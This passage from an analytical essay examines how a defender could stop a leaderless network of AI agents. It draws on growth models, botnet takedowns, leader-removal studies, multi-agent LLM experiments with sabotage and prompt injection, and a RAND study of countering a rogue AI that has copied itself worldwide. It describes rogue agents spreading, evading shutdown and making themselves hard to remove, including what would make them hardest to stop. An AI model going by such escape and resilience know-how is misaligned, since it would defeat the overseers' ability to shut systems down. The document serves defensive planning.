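Suppose the agents take five minutes to elect a new leader, and the defender takes two hours to find and remove each one. The system then has no leader for five minutes in every 125, or 4% of the time. To keep it leaderless half the time, the defender would have to find and remove each new leader within five minutes.

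A newly elected leader lacks the old one's information, though. If it needs another half hour to read the records before directing anybody, and the defender's two hours start only then, the system has no working leader for 35 minutes in every 155, or 23% of the time. Destroying the leaders' notes might help the defender more than finding leaders faster. But if the agents work well without a leader, even that much time without one may matter little.

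### Where the growth model fails

The logistic equation assumes that every agent can start others, that a new agent is useful at once, and that the defender is equally likely to stop any agent. It also keeps the rates fixed, although the defender may learn to stop agents faster with practice. When only a few agents are left, chance also matters, and a population that should recover on average may die out.

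The comparison with a growing population suits agents that copy themselves. Many agents can't start others, and the software may limit those that can. In the July incident, OpenAI's own test launched the agents. An outside program that launches agents keeps doing so no matter how many are running. If it starts 100 an hour and each runs for an average of one hour before the defender removes it, the number settles at about 100. Halving that time leaves about 50, but no removal rate can keep the number at zero unless the defender stops the launcher.

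Agents that do start others need computing power, credentials and a model to run on, and these determine the numbers in the equation. Computing power largely sets the ceiling $K$. Halving $K$ in the example would cut the population from 500 to 250 with no change in the removal rate. If the agents lose the credential that lets them start new instances, their growth rate $r$ falls to zero. The defender who had been stuck at 500 agents would then have about 25 left after three hours of stopping them at the same rate as before.

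Cutting off the model is even more drastic. Agents that call a model on a company's servers can't choose another action once the company refuses their requests, though commands they have already started may keep running.

### No controller, but still a way to stop it

A system with no controller can still be attacked effectively. The four premises describe one way for an attack to succeed, and the lack of a controller rules out only that one. For example, an attacker could still stop a fleet with no flagship by cutting off its fuel.

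Even a diffuse system may depend on something all its agents share. The seven peers in the invented example had no leader, but all their work stopped when they lost the board. Removing a board is less effective if the agents need it only to coordinate, because they can go on acting separately or set up another. An agent that loses its computing power or its model can't do either.

The more alternatives agents have for a resource, the more a defender has to cut off. Suppose the agents rent machines from five companies, hold forty stolen credentials and all use one hosted model. They need all three kinds of resource, so the defender can stop them by blocking their access to the model, which has the fewest alternatives. If the agents have copied a model's weights to the machines they rent, the defender might turn to the five companies instead. The forty credentials would be the easiest target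 if a single organisation had issued them and could cancel them all at once.

Blocking a shared dependency can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the system, because the same hosted model may serve thousands of other customers. The company that runs the model may be able to close only the agents' accounts, but it has to identify them first, and how long the block lasts depends on how fast the agents can get new ones.

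A defender can also stop many parts at once. Baran wanted an enemy to have to destroy "n of n stations" to stop a distributed network, but he didn't claim that the network was indestructible. Destroying every station takes a lot of effort when each one needs its own weapons, but stopping every software agent can take very little. If 1,000 agents with no leader all run in one company's data centre, an engineer may be able to end them with one command.

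Many agents can also be stopped at once if they are similar. Baran's earlier paper, *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962), explains that spare parts can make a system exponentially more reliable, provided that the parts fail more or less independently. If a message has a 10% chance of stopping each of five agents, it stops all five once in 100,000 attempts when they respond independently, but once in ten when they are copies that always respond alike.

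The hardest case for a defender would be agents with different weights, on separately owned machines, that need no common credential or server. The defender would have to disable each machine separately, like the enemy in another of Baran's examples, who fires 1,000 weapons at 1,000 stations and then fires another 1,000. If each weapon has an even chance of destroying its station, about 250 stations survive. An enemy who can't tell which stations are already gone needs ten rounds, or 10,000 weapons, to bring the expected number of survivors below one, while an enemy who can tell needs only about 2,000 weapons. A defender who knew which machines were still running would likewise need about four fifths fewer attempts, as long as the agents couldn't add new machines between rounds.

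## What happened when leaders, servers and agents were removed

Criminal botnets are close to the hardest case for a defender. A botnet is a collection of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The computers belong to many people in many countries, so no company can switch them all off. Police and security researchers have repeatedly tried to take down botnets, some with central servers and some without, so the results are a rough test of whether central servers make a network easier to take down.

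### Emotet and GameOver Zeus

Emotet's operators used central servers to control the machines it infected. Europol, the European Union's police agency, put the number of servers at several hundred. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of them and redirected the infected machines to police servers. The US Justice Department estimated that Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers since April 2020. Three months after the seizure, an update from the German police removed the program from the machines that still had it.

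Emotet returned that November, about ten months later, when another botnet, Trickbot, began installing a new version of Emotet on machines Trickbot already controlled. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, around 8% of the earlier figure, though the two counts cover different periods and probably used different methods. Ukrainian police had identified two people who kept the old servers running, but others still had the program and knew how to use it.

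Machines infected with GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, passed instructions and stolen data to one another over a peer-to-peer network instead of all contacting a central server. In *SoK: P2PWNED*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) studied eleven peer-to-peer botnets, some with more than a million machines. They explain that many such botnets resist takedowns far better than centralised ones because they have no single point of failure. But the machines have to hold information about one another, so an outsider may be able to list the members or feed them false information.

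Two of the paper's co-authors, Tillmann Werner and Brett Stone-Gross, tried to take over GameOver Zeus in January 2013. According to Garrett Graff's 2017 account in the magazine Wired, they controlled 99% of the network at one point. However, a few machines were still in contact with the operators' servers. In the second week, the operators used that connection to send out a software update and took the network back.

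The FBI and its partners tried again in June 2014, with help from the same two researchers. This time they disrupted the peer network, closed the operators' backup channels and seized servers together. A month later, the Justice Department reported that nearly all the active infected machines communicated only with a substitute server that a court had authorised. The number of infected machines had fallen by only 31%, so most still carried the program, but they could no longer receive the criminals' orders.

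Researchers found a new version of GameOver Zeus in July 2014. It had no peer-to-peer network and had to start infecting machines from scratch. US prosecutors had charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but nobody arrested him. In 2015 the US government offered $3 million for information leading to his capture.

| Operation | Servers | Peer network | Operators | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
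| GameOver Zeus, 2013 | Not seized | 99% taken over | Free | Operators regained control in the second week |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Seized | Disrupted | Leader charged but not arrested | New version within six weeks, without the old machines |
| Emotet, 2021 | Seized | None | Some identified | New version after about ten months |

It took two attempts to cut GameOver Zeus off from its operators, but the old network then stayed cut off. Emotet was taken down on the first attempt but later came back. These cases suggest that a network's structure affects how hard it is to take down, while how long it stays down depends more on whether its operators are free and able to rebuild. Two botnets are too few to be sure, especially as Trickbot helped Emotet come back and the 2014 operation against GameOver Zeus benefited from the mistakes of 2013.

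A more recent campaign, Operation Endgame, targeted several botnets and their operators at once. In May 2024, Europol announced four arrests, the takedown of more than 100 servers and the seizure of more than 2,000 internet domains. A year later, police took down about 300 more servers and issued 20 arrest warrants. Europol said this second round targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first. Both rounds also targeted Bumblebee and Trickbot. In November 2025, a third round took down more than 1,000 servers. Because the rounds had partly different targets, the rising server count doesn't show whether the criminals or the police were gaining ground.

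Botnets are only a limited guide to diffuse systems. GameOver Zeus connected its machines in a distributed network, but its operators still decided what the machines did. When the police cut the machines off from those operators, the machines did not choose new victims or appoint a new leader, but a network of AI agents might do both.

### Why studies of armed groups disagree

Members of an armed group can make decisions and replace a leader, so in this respect they are more like AI agents than infected computers are. Political scientists have studied for decades what happens when governments kill or capture these leaders, and they disagree about whether it works.

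In a 2009 study, Jenna Jordan examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost a leader. She counted a removal as successful if the group was inactive for the next two years. By this standard removal often failed, and groups that lost a leader were no more likely to collapse than groups in general. Large, old and religious groups were especially likely to survive.

Bryan Price reached a more favourable conclusion in 2012 from data on 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008. Groups that lost their leader were more likely to end than groups that didn't, and more than eight times as likely if they lost the leader in their first year. The effect fell by about half over a group's first ten years, and may have disappeared after about twenty.

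In the same year, Patrick Johnston studied insurgencies, in which armed groups fight a government for power or territory. He compared successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders, 118 in all. After a successful attempt, the war was more likely to end soon, the government was more likely to win, and attacks were more likely to decrease.

The disagreement arises partly from whether a study sets a deadline for the group to end. Suppose a group has a 5% chance of ending in any year, and losing its leader raises this to 10%. The chance that it ends within two years is then 19%, compared with just under 10% otherwise. A study with a two-year deadline would find that removal failed in about four cases out of five. Price set no deadline and compared how long groups lasted, so he would have found from the same groups that removal doubled the yearly chance of ending.

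The measured success rate also depends on whether a study counts removals or groups. Suppose five small groups each lose one leader and collapse, while a sixth loses fifteen leaders and survives. The success rate is five in twenty if the study counts removals, but five in six if it counts groups. Jordan counted removals, so many of the failed removals in her data came from groups that had survived many of them.

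Governments also don't choose their targets at random. They may go after a leader because the group is dangerous, or because it is already weak enough for them to reach him. A group that lasts thirty years also gives them far more chances to remove its leader than one that collapses in its first year. Johnston compares successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones, which avoids part of this problem because the government had decided to attack in both cases. The comparison works best if luck determines which attempts succeed. If armies with better intelligence both remove more leaders and win more wars, it will overstate the effect of removing leaders.

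Finally, the studies measure different kinds of success. A group can carry out fewer attacks, or lose a war, and still exist. Someone trying to stop a system of agents from stealing data would care about a sharp fall in thefts even if the system survived.

The analogy between armed groups and teams of AI agents is weak in several places. Price argued that leaders of terrorist groups are hard to replace, partly because secret, violent groups rarely have a clear succession plan. A team of agents can replace its coordinator with another instance of the same model. Old armed groups may survive because they have built up deputies and routines over decades, while agents can have standbys and a shared record from the start. But killing a leader can create a martyr and bring in recruits, and there is no evidence that stopping an instance has this effect on other instances. A company can also sometimes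 stop all of its own agents at once, which a government can't do with fighters.

### Teams with a faulty worker

Researchers have more control over what fails in experiments with language-model teams. They can test a worker that makes mistakes, an orchestrator that disappears, or an orchestrator that keeps giving orders after someone has corrupted it. Most experiments have studied faulty workers.

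Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one bad worker into each of six existing systems, two for each of three structures. They either rewrote the worker's instructions so that it would make errors the other agents were unlikely to notice, or altered its messages, by default replacing a fifth of the lines in each with wrong ones. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and their tasks were coding, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging text quality.

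| Structure | How the agents communicate | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | An agent at the top, with others that also talk to each other | 5.5 |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other | 10.5 |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |

The scores run from 0 to 100. The paper's conclusion gives falls of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems under the two methods, which don't match the fall of 5.5 in its results. The three structures ranked in the same order for both models and both methods.

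Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to an agent at the top that sees several answers to the same question. In one hierarchical system, for example, two debaters argue and a judge decides, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. In a chain with a single coder, if the coder is faulty, the tester receives only the faulty code. The protection may therefore come from having two agents do the same job. An orchestrator whose five reviewers each look for something different would have no second answer to compare.

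The type of task may also have affected the result. A faulty worker lowered scores by 22.6 points in coding but by only 4.7 in translation. One linear system and one flat system did only coding, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, so the averages may make the hierarchical systems look better than they should.

Obvious errors in the code sometimes helped, because another agent asked for a correction and the worker fixed an older bug at the same time. Subtle errors did more harm. In one example, agents noticed a bug in a piece of code, but in all six systems they accepted the same code after somebody added a comment saying that the bug was fixed.

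Extra checking repaired most of the damage. A chain of three agents scored 76.2 in coding without a faulty agent and 43.3 when one agent's instructions had been altered. The score rose back to 75.0 when the agents could challenge one another's work and an additional agent inspected and corrected every message. However, the inspector is a new central point of failure, because a faulty one could presumably corrupt everything the others send.

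Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, tested deliberate attacks instead of simple errors. They built teams of four agents for work in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, and tried 300 attacks on them with ten models. In one arrangement an orchestrator assigned the work, in another the agents took turns in a fixed order, and in a third, called a swarm, each agent chose who went next. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the ten models.

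| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed turns | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent sabotages the work | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Agents with similar jobs contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Malicious text in a tool's result or other outside source | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Malicious text in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |

An orchestrator made almost no difference against a single saboteur. It seems to have helped a lot against malicious text from outside sources, but not because the teams recognised the attack. Teams with an orchestrator refused in fewer than 4% of these cases. In most of the other failed attacks, the team tried to do what the text asked and failed. In a second software framework, teams with and without an orchestrator had nearly equal safety scores, at 37.1% and 36.0%.

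### Teams that lose contact with their commander

A team can lose its orchestrator without an attack if messages stop getting through. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, studied this in a simulated game where four defenders protect an area from two or four intruders for 40 seconds. A language model makes the decisions for each intruder. The game is two-dimensional and pauses while the models run, so it tests coordination more than speed.

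The four defenders worked in one of three ways. In the commander team, one defender's model assigned tasks to all four. In the consensus team, the defenders bid for tasks and exchanged messages to run an auction, which gave each task to one defender. In the independent team, the defenders made the same kind of bids but held no auction, so two of them could chase the same intruder. Across the four network conditions without false reports, at least one intruder got through in 32% of games against the commander team, 29% against the independent team and 15% against the consensus team.

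Ullah and colleagues then compared each team's results with its own results on a perfect network. The table shows the change in how often intruders got through, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Problem | Commander | Consensus | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages lost in bursts | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
| One defender sends false reports | +12 (−4 to +27) | +5 (−6 to +16) | +3 (−14 to +21) |
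| Short radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | −2 (−13 to +10) | +12 (−3 to +26) |

The commander team did worst in all three cases, but only the effect of short radio range on that team is clearly different from zero. When the range was short, 61% of the commander's orders that would have changed a defender's task reached the defender. A defender in the consensus team could still act on its own bids when it lost contact.

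Part of the commander's overall disadvantage was unrelated to the network. Only 16 of the 39,077 tasks its model assigned were searches for intruders, so intruders went unseen 59% of the time, compared with 41% against the consensus team. The consensus team also relied on a formula that Ullah and colleagues had designed for the game, and its models could adjust the bids only by choosing among prepared options. When the researchers let the same inexpensive model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, set the formula's weights, intruders got through in 53% of games instead of 15%. The comparison is therefore partly between a language model and a carefully designed formula.

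The study by Ullah and colleagues shows little about the effect of losing the commander, because they did not test that loss separately or test a team that couldn't replace its commander. A defender that intercepts an intruder drops out of the game, and this can happen to the commander. The remaining defender with the lowest number then takes over automatically and plans from what it knows. The team doesn't need an election to find its next commander, because every defender always knows where its teammates are, even on a bad network.

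Neither study tests the case that matters most to a defender, in which agents lose a coordinator without warning and have to notice its absence and choose another over an unreliable network. The removal experiments by Lu and colleagues come closer, since their teams scored low or zero in every combination that lacked the orchestrator, but those teams had no standby.

### An orchestrator that gives the wrong orders

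Corrupting an orchestrator can do more damage than removing it. A standby that takes over only when the orchestrator stops sending messages won't replace a corrupted one, because it is still sending them. The workers also have little to indicate that its instructions are bad. Police used a similar idea against botnets when they redirected infected machines to their own server.

Evidence from agent teams is limited. In a small additional test, Huang and colleagues gave faulty instructions to an agent that assigned work and, separately, to the agent that carried it out. The faulty task-giver did more harm in both systems they tested. In one, the coding score was 25.3 with a faulty task-giver and 29.3 with a faulty worker. In the other, the scores were 22.0 and 26.8. Neither system was among the hierarchical ones that had coped well with a faulty worker, so the study doesn't show how a hierarchy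 would fare with a faulty agent at the top.

Kavathekar and colleagues warn that an orchestrator is a single point of failure, but their main experiments don't include a corrupted one. The closest test puts malicious text in the user's request, which the orchestrator reads when it makes its plan. These attacks succeeded 82% of the time with an orchestrator and 68% in a swarm. Two Gemini models account for almost all of this gap. For the other eight models, the rates were 80% with an orchestrator and 78.5% in a swarm.

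Ullah and colleagues deceived the commander but never corrupted it. One of the other defenders reported an intruder in the wrong place, and the commander accepted at least one such report in 55 of 60 games. Intruders got through in 22 of those games with the inexpensive model in command, and in four with GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model. A better model may therefore make a central commander harder to mislead, at least with simple false reports like these, which changed an intruder's position but no agent's instructions.

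### An AI spread across the world's computers

In all these cases, somebody could reach at least part of the system. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has copied itself to computers around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He looks only for measures that have global reach and that the United States could take quickly by itself. This excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter the AI or persuade it to stop. The measures that ended the July 2026 incident were local.

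The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take roughly 150. Even then, the damage is very hard to predict. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses could also cripple the power grid and the computers that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

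The second option targets the connections between the copies. Vermeer considers three parts of the internet: the system that routes data, the system that translates names such as web addresses into numerical addresses, and the cables and exchange points.

- Shutting down routing would require control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and many of them are outside the United States.
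- The naming system looks easier to reach, because twelve organisations run its root servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- The physical network has more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. It wouldn't stop all of it, because satellites and private connections would remain.

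These measures attack a network that the AI shares with banking, public safety, traffic control and much of industry, so an outage would disrupt all of them. It would also only break the AI's own network into fragments, each of which might still do harm.

The third option uses other software to attack the AI's computing power or its running copies. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power that the AI needs. Other programs would search for copies of the AI and delete them. In the growth model of the previous section, the vermin would lower the ceiling $K$ and the deleting programs would raise the removal rate $a$. This is the most selective of the three options and the most speculative. Nobody has built such tools for this purpose, and Vermeer warns that people might lose control of them too.

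He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and try to prevent one. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. An internet shutdown would make this harder. It would also leave the AI's copies in place, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.
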